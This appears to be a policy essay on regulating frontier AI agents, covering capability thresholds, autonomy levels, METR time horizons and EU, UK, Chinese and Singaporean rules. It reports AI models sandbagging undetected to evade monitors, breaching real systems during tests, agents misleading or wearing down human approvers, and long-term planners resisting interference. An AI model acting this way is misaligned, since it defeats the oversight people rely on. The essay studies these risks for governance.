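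Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A model could do badly on purpose to avoid stricter treatment, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. This does not mean Astra sandbagged in the tests that put it in the Critical tier, which it plainly did not fail. But a low score from a similar model would be weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than a high score would be that it has one. OpenAI's framework recommends using a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability if sandbagging is a concern.

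Testing can do harm. The attack on Hugging Face began as a hacking evaluation, and Axios reports that Anthropic afterwards found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. A government that requires such tests would have to make sure that the testers, including any outside companies, can contain the models.

Finally, a threshold covers only the dangers that someone chose to test for. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025 because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm, although the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess harmful manipulation. Raman and colleagues think that focusing on spectacular misuse can distract developers from harms such as large-scale discrimination, which may build up gradually and involve no unusual ability.

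### The incentive not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the more basic objection that if a law applies only to models with known dangerous properties, a developer can avoid it by not finding out whether its models have them. They warn of "perverse incentives" for companies to avoid investigating, analysing and disclosing what their models can do. This would be especially harmful because the public currently learns much of what it knows about these dangers from the companies.

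A company could avoid triggering stricter duties without lying, by running fewer tests, giving the model less computation, stopping when the results became worrying, or leaving its findings vague. With Astra, OpenAI's discovery led to delays, extra monitoring and restrictions on a valuable product, which a company might avoid by testing or reporting less thoroughly.

OpenAI investigated and published its findings despite this incentive. But the company could decide for itself how to respond to them, and it released Astra 27 days after its first warning. A developer might be less open if such a warning allowed a regulator to block the release. Outsiders also cannot count the cases in which a company chose not to investigate.

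Governments could make testing compulsory and have someone other than the developer do it. Under OpenAI's framework, outsiders test a model's abilities only if OpenAI thinks the model warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". ARI would instead have government teams test the models of every covered developer. A second team would continuously examine each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest American banks. The testers could find that a model had crossed a threshold and the developer had done nothing, and the examiners could find that a company had never run the tests it promised.

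This removes much of the benefit of not looking, but outside testers would still need the developers' help. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on developers for the foreseeable future, even if independent testing grows far beyond its current capacity. ARI concedes that there is no healthy market in independent verification yet, and doubts that government staff could continuously examine every developer if the law covered more of them.

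The way a law treats uncertainty could also reduce the incentive. If safety buffers grow with measurement error, as the Oxford report recommends, a developer that tests carelessly will face stricter duties than one that tests well. A legislature could go further and adopt the standard that OpenAI applied to Astra on 7 August, when it tightened security because it could not rule out a Critical ability. A company that had not tested for such an ability would then have to treat its model as dangerous until it had evidence that the model was not.

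## How to grade a system by how independently it acts

Two companies can deploy the same model and expose the public to very different risks. Suppose both use it as an agent that issues refunds, but one has a clerk confirm each refund and the other lets the agent issue them overnight without review. A capability test would give the same result for both, but a mistake at the second company could repeat hundreds of times before anyone noticed. Some researchers therefore want stricter rules for systems that act more independently.

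A system needs both agency and autonomy to act independently. Agency comes from the model's training and the tools attached to it, while autonomy comes from how a company or user deploys it. To reduce agency, a government has to change what developers build, but it may only have to make a company change a setting to reduce autonomy.

### One research task at five levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the user a different role at each of five levels. In their running example, a user wants a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and the model, its tools and the request are the same at every level.

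At Level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the work and opens the browser herself. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a document when she clicks a button, and offers lines of code when she starts to chart the data. It carries out nothing without her approval.

At Level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it, assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis for herself. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells her and she decides to skip it. She can take over the agent's tasks at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references.

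A Level 3 agent does most of the work, and the user acts as a consultant. The agent asks her which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with her. She can pause it, comment on its draft or tell it to leave out the statistics until she has seen the research questions, but she can't edit the draft or take control herself.

At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows her its plan but doesn't ask for feedback, and it chooses the datasets alone. It contacts her only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires her consent. Before writing the report, it proposes making it a casual document with bullet points, which she can accept or reject.

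At Level 5, the user is an observer. The agent finds the sources, downloads the data, writes the code and delivers a finished report, and it tries another route when something blocks it. The user can read its activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

The same essay proposes "autonomy certificates" based on these levels. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent along with evidence that it stays at or below that level. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent were given a new tool or used in a new environment.

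To grade an agent, testers would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it failed to reach a chosen score, they would let a user approve or reject its actions, then give advice, and so on, increasing the help until it passed. The least help it needed would determine its level. That level would depend on the agent's capability, so a very capable agent designed to consult people might still pass alone and be graded Level 5. For a certificate, testers would also have to check that the agent stops and asks where it is supposed to.

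A law that borrowed these levels would also need to require that the "user" be a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang allow the user to be another AI agent, so an agent could count as Level 4 when its approver is a second piece of software and no person is involved.

### Liability that follows control

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the European think tank Interface, also has five levels but uses them to decide who pays when an agent causes harm. The levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how the agent acts, and which tools and outside systems it can reach, so they combine autonomy with generality and agency.

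The model for this scheme is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. A 2018 act protects the occupant from civil claims. An insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the crash.

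If a restaurant's marketing agent published a false accusation about a rival after the owner had read and approved the post, the owner would be the main person to blame. If a Level 5 agent published it without asking, more of the liability would shift to the companies that built the agent. Interface is inconsistent about where this shift begins. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at Levels 3 and 4, but in its main text, it stays with the user through Level 3.

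The comparison with cars has limits, and the brief acknowledges several of them. A car does one job in a fairly predictable setting, and British officials must authorise a self-driving model before anyone uses it on the road. Agents had no such approval process, so users had to choose them more carefully. Interface would leave users with part of the liability at Level 5, because some would otherwise deploy very independent agents carelessly. Self-driving cars were also not yet in use on British roads when the brief came out in April 2025, so there was no record to learn from.

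Interface expects its scheme to encourage developers to build better controls, such as approval steps for payments, because a developer whose customers have real control would owe less. But the same incentive could produce worse controls, such as repeated confirmation boxes added mainly so that the user is legally in charge when something goes wrong.

### Measuring agency by the length of a task

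The best-known measure of agency comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

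P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at least four times in five only on tasks that take a person less than seven hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, up from about one hour in March 2025, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, so a legal limit set just above the best current model's horizon would soon apply to most new models. In January, using an older set of tasks, METR (2026) had estimated that horizons doubled about every 196 days over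 the whole period it studied.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's score. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the tasks then available. METR has since added longer tasks, but how long they take people remains uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about these human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours could then have a true horizon as short as 12 hours or as long as 62, and a regulator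 with a 24-hour threshold could not be confident whether the model was above it.

Equal ratios on the scale do not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Most of METR's tasks are well-defined software work that a computer can grade. The November update included some that require judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Work inside companies is even messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with OpenAI's and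 Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR says a time horizon describes how hard a task is. It isn't the length of time an agent can be left alone, since an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. The horizon measures a mix of agency and software skill, and gives no information about autonomy.

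### Measuring autonomy in products and in use

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at autonomy in finished products. They chose 30 widely used agents that could make at least three tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) without help. For each agent, they recorded 45 pieces of information from public documents and correspondence with developers, including its level on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale.

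At the end of 2025, chat assistants were mostly at Levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser were at Levels 4 and 5. Business agents worked at Level 1 or 2 while a customer was setting them up, but often ran at Levels 3 to 5 once deployed, when an incoming email could trigger them with nobody watching. Twenty of the 30 systems had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four of the others ran on their own without one.

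The Index grades autonomy from companies' descriptions, because its researchers did not test how the agents behaved. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety and social impact, and no sign of outside testing for 23 of the agents. A regulator would need the power to demand documents to grade many of these products.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring the autonomy that people actually grant. The company analysed sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. It timed each Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

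That increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that people's habits were changing as well as the technology. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Autonomy can therefore double without any change to the model, and no test of the model would detect it.

Anthropic concludes that users grant models less autonomy than the models can handle, citing METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours. The estimate is weak evidence for this because the five hours measure how long the tasks would take a person, the success rate is only 50%, and the tasks have no real consequences. Anthropic cautions that METR's figure is not directly comparable with its own. Its study also covers only its own models and used Claude to classify the data. When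 Anthropic checked the classifications, Claude had sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the finding that 73% of tool calls had a person involved in some way is probably too high.

### A shopkeeper that failed unpredictably

None of these measures shows how uneven an agent's performance can be. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% score could lead a deployer to expect mediocre results on every task, when the agent may reliably succeed at one task and reliably fail at a similar one.

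Anthropic saw this outside a test suite in 2025, when it had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the project, in which Claude was to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the speciality drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them. By the end of the month the business had lost money. At one point Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

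In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, better tools and another AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then went to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The sums were trivial, but the second phase matters for certifying agents. An inspector who had watched the improved system in Anthropic's offices might have approved it for unsupervised work, yet it failed with different customers. This supports tying a certificate to one environment and describing that environment more narrowly than "an office vending machine".

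### The case for restricting autonomous systems

An agent can do damage directly, for example by breaking into a website, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually hurts no one until a person acts on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the more control people give a system, the greater the risk to people. They are most concerned about systems that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. They cite a 1980 incident in which American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They oppose fully autonomous agents but see value in agents that remain partly under human control.

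*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) discusses "long-term planning agents", systems that plan over long periods far more effectively than people can. If a developer trains such an agent to get as much reward as possible, and people can withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to stop them from interfering. A test is unlikely to reveal this, because a capable enough agent could behave well until it had a real opportunity to stop them. The article concludes that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

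This would go much further than a limit on autonomy. If the argument is right, requiring approval for each action would not make such an agent safe, since the agent could mislead the person approving it. The argument depends largely on whether training produces a system that pursues reward as a goal or one that has only learned habits that earned reward in the past. Legislators would also have to define "sufficiently capable", which again raises the difficulties of measuring capability and compute.

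In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative to building such agents. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain data and answer questions with explicit probabilities, but it would not pursue goals of its own. It could help researchers, and it could also check agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm.

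Interface favours classifying agents by autonomy because this accounts for how much control users keep, which tests of a model's abilities don't measure. Companies could also comply quickly with a limit on autonomy, since restoring a human check takes far less time than retraining a model.

### Where autonomy works badly as a trigger

A system that acts very independently may be unable to do serious harm. In Anthropic's study, Claude scored customers' tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and separately for risk, and Anthropic averaged each score across similar actions.

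| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring whether computer systems are working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Still, a law that applied to systems with an autonomy score of 7 or higher would cover the meeting reminders but not the chemicals. Supporters of an autonomy trigger could respond by combining it with a measure of capability or possible damage, but autonomy would then no longer be the main trigger.

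Models and agents are also hard to separate in law. A model that only produces text becomes an agent when someone writes a program that passes its requests to a tool, returns the results and repeats the cycle. The software that does this is public for seven of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, and nearly all 30 rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A law that exempted non-agentic models would therefore leave most of an agent's components unregulated. Scientist AI could also be turned into an agent, because a user could keep asking it which action would best achieve some goal and have a program carry out the answers. The model's developer may not notice. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into a single session of agent activity.

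A system's autonomy can also change within minutes. ChatGPT Agent answers ordinary questions at Level 1 and takes actions on websites at up to Level 4 in the same window, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise which requests will have real consequences. Agents built with HubSpot's Breeze ask for approval by default, but customers can let automatically triggered agents run without it. If officials graded each product by the highest level it allows, strict duties would apply to a chat assistant even when it was answering an ordinary question. Grading each session instead would require officials to see how millions of people use their software. A law could avoid grading by requiring consent for particular actions. Some browser agents already pause before logins and payments.

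Rules of that kind work only if the person giving consent pays attention. Anthropic reports in a later study that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and few could examine every command for that long. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an agent working against its user's interests could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. It also notes that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

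Anthropic opposes laws that would make people approve every action an agent takes. It has some evidence that experienced users instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. In Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually than new users do but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic sells these agents, so it would benefit from lighter rules. It concedes that programmers can test code before releasing it, while checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it.

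A narrower rule could require human approval only for irreversible actions. These made up 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, few enough for a person to consider each one properly. But the software would have to identify such an action before taking it, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang list deciding which actions are consequential as an unsolved problem for Level 4 agents.

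## How existing laws treat AI agents

The EU's AI Act does not define AI agents or set duties specifically for them. According to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a European Commission help page for companies, the Act's existing definitions cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and its interface makes the whole product an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on testing their safety.

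In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) also read the EU AI Act as covering agents. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment and can influence its physical or virtual surroundings, and this definition fits agents well. They think legislators chose this general wording so that they would not have to rewrite the law whenever designs changed.

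### One office agent and three companies

Suppose a software firm builds an office agent on another company's frontier model and sells it to an accountancy practice. The practice connects the agent to its staff's email, calendars and shared files. It reads incoming messages, drafts replies and books meetings.

The model's developer has the duties that apply to models with systemic risk, whoever uses the model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives some detail on what these duties mean for agents. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a developer that signs the Code must evaluate its model as part of a larger system with tools, not only by asking it single questions. It must also consider whether the model could evade human oversight or collude with other AI systems. But the Code only lists possible safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and software to monitor incidents,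 and lets the developer decide which are suitable. It doesn't specifically address emergency stops. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

The software firm is the provider of an AI system. Managing email and calendars is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the firm avoids the high-risk duties if it consistently excludes high-risk uses such as hiring. It must still obey the ban on harmful manipulation, which the Commission considers particularly relevant to agents. Since 2 August 2026, it must also make sure people know when they are interacting with AI. Nannini and colleagues think this duty covers clients who receive the agent's emails as well as the staff who use it.

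The accountancy practice has few duties under the AI Act while it uses the agent this way, but data protection law still makes it responsible for the personal data in its clients' emails.

The Act therefore leaves some basic precautions to the companies' judgment. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent built only to summarise email needs permission to read messages, but not to send or delete them. They want the connection to the email service to enforce that limit, so that the agent can't send anything even if a malicious message tricks it into trying. Instructing the model isn't enough, because it may have learned in training to get around human oversight. However, they derive this requirement from the Act's cybersecurity article, which covers only high-risk systems. Read-only access would be good engineering for the accountancy practice's agent, but the Act does not require it.

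If the software firm sold the same agent for ranking job applicants, from December 2027 it would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including a way for a person to stop the agent safely. Gardhouse and colleagues find that although the provider must specify how people should oversee the agent, the Act does not clearly require the customer to carry out complicated oversight measures. The customer's clearer duties include monitoring the agent and suspending it if it appears dangerous.

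### When the agent gains a new tool

Suppose the software firm then adds a tool that lets the office agent pay invoices. A forged invoice that could previously have led to a badly judged draft reply could now cost the practice €40,000.

Under the AI Act, a change of this kind is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. The ordinary office agent never needed an assessment, and paying invoices is not on the high-risk list, so the software firm can add the tool without any new check under the Act.

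Adding the payment tool does not make the software firm responsible for the underlying model either, because connecting a tool requires no training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute.

If the practice instead asked the agent to rank job applicants, the practice would take on a provider's duties. The provider of an agent that is already high-risk can let it choose from a list of tools that the provider tested and documented before sale. If the provider later adds a tool it had not planned for, the agent could need a new assessment.

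A company that makes a tool for AI agents, such as a payment tool, may have no duties under the EU AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that toolmakers are usually neither model providers nor system providers, even though their products largely determine what an agent can do. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts between the provider and its suppliers. The EU's AI Office can publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

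### Rules tied to fixed products

The payment tool illustrates Gardhouse and colleagues' main criticism of the Act. The Act's duties apply to models and systems, whose risks companies assess mostly before sale. An agent's risks also depend on its tools, its permissions and where it works, all of which can change later. An agent can therefore become more dangerous without the companies responsible for it taking on any additional duties.

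They also describe a "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape what an agent does but none sees the whole system. Suppose the office agent pays the forged invoice. The model failed to spot the forgery, the software firm set no payment limit, the practice had turned off manual approval, and the toolmaker did not check that the names on the invoice and the bank account matched. Each company could have prevented the loss, but none knew what the others had left undone. The problem also makes the Act's duty to report serious incidents harder to apply, because that duty depends on establishing a causal link to the AI system or model.

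Some of the high-risk requirements are hard to apply to agents. The Act requires appropriate accuracy, which testers can check in software that reads medical scans by comparing its answers with known diagnoses. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities when allocating scarce housing assistance. There may be no single correct decision to compare with the agent's. Requiring a stop button also does little good if the agent has already done something irreversible.

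The Act makes some allowance for change by requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a product's life and monitor it after sale, so part of the dispute is about how well those duties will work. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite a study of 106 AI uses in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. The study dates from March 2023, before the EU adopted the Act or drafted its guidelines on classification, so the uncertainty may now be smaller.

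In another respect, their criticism may be too mild. Most of their analysis concerns high-risk agents that run on a model with systemic risk, and these agents are subject to the most rules. The accountancy practice's agent is subject to far fewer, and its payment tool would not change that.

Gardhouse and colleagues want governments to pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, and to use contract law, liability law and financial regulation. They also suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report, since no single company can see how agents from different companies interact.

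### Agents whose behaviour drifts

An agent can also change without anyone adding a tool. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. The agent may adapt as its provider expected, for instance by choosing among its documented tools, which requires no new assessment. It may continue to train on data it encounters in use, which could be a substantial modification if the provider had not planned and tested for it. Or its behaviour may drift because it accumulates memory over many sessions or combines its tools in ways nobody foresaw.

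They conclude that companies cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" in the EU. For example, a hiring agent might remember which applicants managers chose to interview and, after a year, rank graduates of two universities higher than it used to, even though its model weights and tools haven't changed. The provider would have to work out whether this is ordinary variation, of the kind it saw in its tests, or a real change in how the agent judges people.

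If the provider kept no record of what was in the agent's memory at each stage, it may be unable to show that the agent still behaves as it did when the provider assessed it, or even to determine whether the agent needs a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues argue that such a provider fails the Act's requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

The reasoning is persuasive, but the conclusion applies only to drift that the provider cannot trace, and the same paper describes how to trace it. A provider can save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the results of the original tests, and investigate when the difference passes a set limit. This would be expensive, and current monitoring software is not designed for it, but it would not require a scientific breakthrough.

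The paper also presents its conclusion as current law. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027, so the conclusion is better read as a prediction about how the law will apply then. No authority has yet had to decide whether untraceable drift violates the Act.

### Holding firms to outcomes

Parts of British law require a result and leave the firm to decide how to achieve it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study partly funded by Microsoft, gives financial regulation and data protection as examples. Financial firms must achieve the outcomes set by the Financial Conduct Authority, and some of their managers are personally responsible for this. Under data protection law, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must comply with the rules and be able to prove it. If an organisation lets an AI agent make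 some of those decisions, they still count as the organisation's own, because it chose to use the agent.

Similar data protection rules apply in the EU. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and it recovered debts from them in ways that did lasting damage. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the results.

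An outcome duty avoids several of the difficulties with the AI Act. If the accountancy practice's agent emails a client's tax return to a stranger, the practice has failed in its duty to keep the data secure, and the regulator does not have to decide whether the agent is high-risk or whether adding its latest tool was a substantial modification.

In practice, these duties are less strict than they look. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and a firm that follows it may only have to fix the problem if something goes wrong. They mostly ask for sound management systems, which can reduce the chance of failure but not remove it, so they find it hard to justify a severe penalty for a single mistake. Reed and colleagues think the real standard is something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. The Financial Conduct Authority has suggested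 it would be unlikely to accept an agent's autonomy as an excuse, but its 2026 Mills Review of AI in retail finance left the question to future reform.

Like capability thresholds, outcome duties can reward firms for not looking for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that barely monitors its agent can plausibly say it did not know of a failure. The AI Act's process duties have an advantage here because they require the user of a high-risk system to monitor it whether or not anything has gone wrong. But a company can complete every required step and still cause harm.

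Another objection is that an outcome duty can punish a firm for a fault in the model that only the developer could have found. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible but would also let regulators act against developers and integrators, according to what each knew and could control.

The AI Act gives individuals no right of their own to sue for a breach, so victims have to seek compensation under other laws. When a tool or a human representative causes harm, liability usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the owner or employer took. These are harder to establish for an AI agent that chooses its own methods.

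A United Nations model law, which countries may adopt, makes the user of an automated system responsible for the contracts it makes unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was not acting as intended. Under that rule, a business whose agent ordered ten office chairs by mistake would probably have to pay for them, but perhaps not if the agent had ordered ten thousand.

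### Registering agents

Even a clear liability rule is of little use to someone who cannot find the responsible firm. If an agent orders goods and never pays, the supplier may have only an email address. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that governments require agents to have lasting public identification. If the law makes the user or the model's developer liable, a register would link each agent to that person or company. Businesses in the United States already register in a similar way and name a representative to accept legal papers, so a person with a claim does not have to trace the shareholders.

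Businesses could also have a legal duty to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as employers must check that a new recruit is allowed to work in the country. Officials could then revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law or did not meet safety requirements. Law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with the agent, which would quickly lose its commercial value. Hadfield describes this as a form of "off-switch".

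Registration would work much better against a dishonest trading agent than against one that breaks into computers. A supplier can check an agent's registration before accepting an order, but the victim of a break-in never agrees to deal with the agent.

Registration does not by itself settle who should pay. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to be able to own property and be sued in their own right, as companies can. They would then have to hold assets or insurance to pay what they owe. Without that requirement, a firm could give its riskiest business to an agent with no money.

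Hadfield's paper describes the agents of mid-2025, which needed users to enter their own names and card details before buying anything, so the user behind a purchase was easy to find. The case for a register becomes stronger as agents do more without their users present.

### China's policy and what binds

China treats agents as a separate subject of policy. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued "Implementation Opinions" on agents. The Opinions define them as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, according to the English translation published by the newsletter Sinocism.

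Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the framework in full. The framework calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. Under the framework, users should be able to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them. It does not specify which decisions belong in each group, so it leaves open whether, for example, an office agent may pay an invoice without asking.

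The Opinions also vary oversight by use. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, including office work, the Opinions recommend self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation. Officials are also to explore registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and list their developers and abilities, which resembles Hadfield's proposal.

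Reports disagree about whether the Opinions are binding. Nair, in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, describes them as a binding regulation that took effect on 15 July 2026. But the translated text contains no penalties or start date, and much of it consists of requests for officials to study or explore ideas. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) concludes that the Opinions lack the force of law, and *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, calls them guidelines. Nair's article also covers separate rules on human-like AI services, which may explain the confusion.

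Other Chinese rules do bind companies that offer agents. The law firm Reed Smith advises that a company offering an agent to outside customers will probably have to file its algorithm and its generative AI service with regulators.

The industry ministry added a more specific requirement on 6 November, in a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), these devices must pass checks on their agents when they are tested for permission to connect to telecoms networks. If a device changes significantly, its maker must report the change and have the device tested as required. The agents should also carry unique identity codes based on national standards.

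*工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026), a Xinhua report on the same notice, adds that experts must assess plans to upgrade agents on devices that people already own. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether agents may operate their apps.

The notice addresses agents that change after sale more directly than the EU's AI Act does, because it can require new tests even if the device's purpose remains harmless. But it covers only agents that come with a device, so it would not cover the accountancy practice's agent, which runs on office computers.

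Industry has also responded to the Opinions' call for self-regulation. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), a technology news report, lists Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei among the 20 organisations behind a voluntary pact published on 4 November. The pact's commitments include improving agents' security and protecting users' rights.

### Singapore's advice to companies

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which the government updated on 20 May 2026 with input from more than 60 organisations, is also voluntary. Hogan Lovells summarise its advice under four headings:

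- assess the risks first, including whether the agent's actions are reversible, and limit its access to tools and data accordingly;
- make particular people accountable, with effective human oversight of high-stakes or irreversible decisions;
- test the agent before use, monitor it afterwards and block tools it should not use;
- tell users what the agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

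Unlike the Chinese document, the framework gives the same advice for every sector. The accountancy practice would therefore consider the payment tool as carefully as a bank would, and would probably still require a person to approve large payments. Security agencies in the United States, Britain and several allied countries published similar guidance in May, recommending that organisations give agents as few permissions as possible and require approval for riskier actions. Neither the framework nor this guidance sets penalties for companies that ignore it.

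### Would a separate legal category help?

The payment tool is a useful test of these approaches because it makes the agent more dangerous without changing the kind of work it does.

| Approach | Effect of adding the payment tool | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No new check, unless the agent's purpose becomes high-risk | Yes |
| UK outcome duties | A regulated firm answers for the results | Yes, within their fields |
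| Hadfield's register | Suppliers can find out who answers for the agent | Proposal only |
| China's Opinions | The user should keep the final say | No |
| China's device notice | Report and testing, if the agent is preinstalled and the change is significant | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | The company reconsiders permissions and approvals | No |

A legal category for agents could close the gap in the first row. The EU could require every agent to have limited permissions and adequate logs, and to be checked again when it gains a powerful tool, even if its use is not on the high-risk list. A register of agents would also need such a category, since officials would have to decide which programs count as agents before they could enforce registration.

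A legal category for AI agents would add much less to liability law. The Dutch regulator held the tax authority responsible without having to decide whether its scoring system was an agent. If an accountancy practice loses a client's data, the client has little reason to care whether the software planned its own steps.

The definition would also be hard to draft. The Commission acknowledges that the line between agents and other AI is unclear and still changing. A category as broad as China's would cover both programs that only send meeting reminders and programs that move money. A legislature could limit the category to agents that take consequential actions, such as making payments, deleting records or writing to people outside the company.

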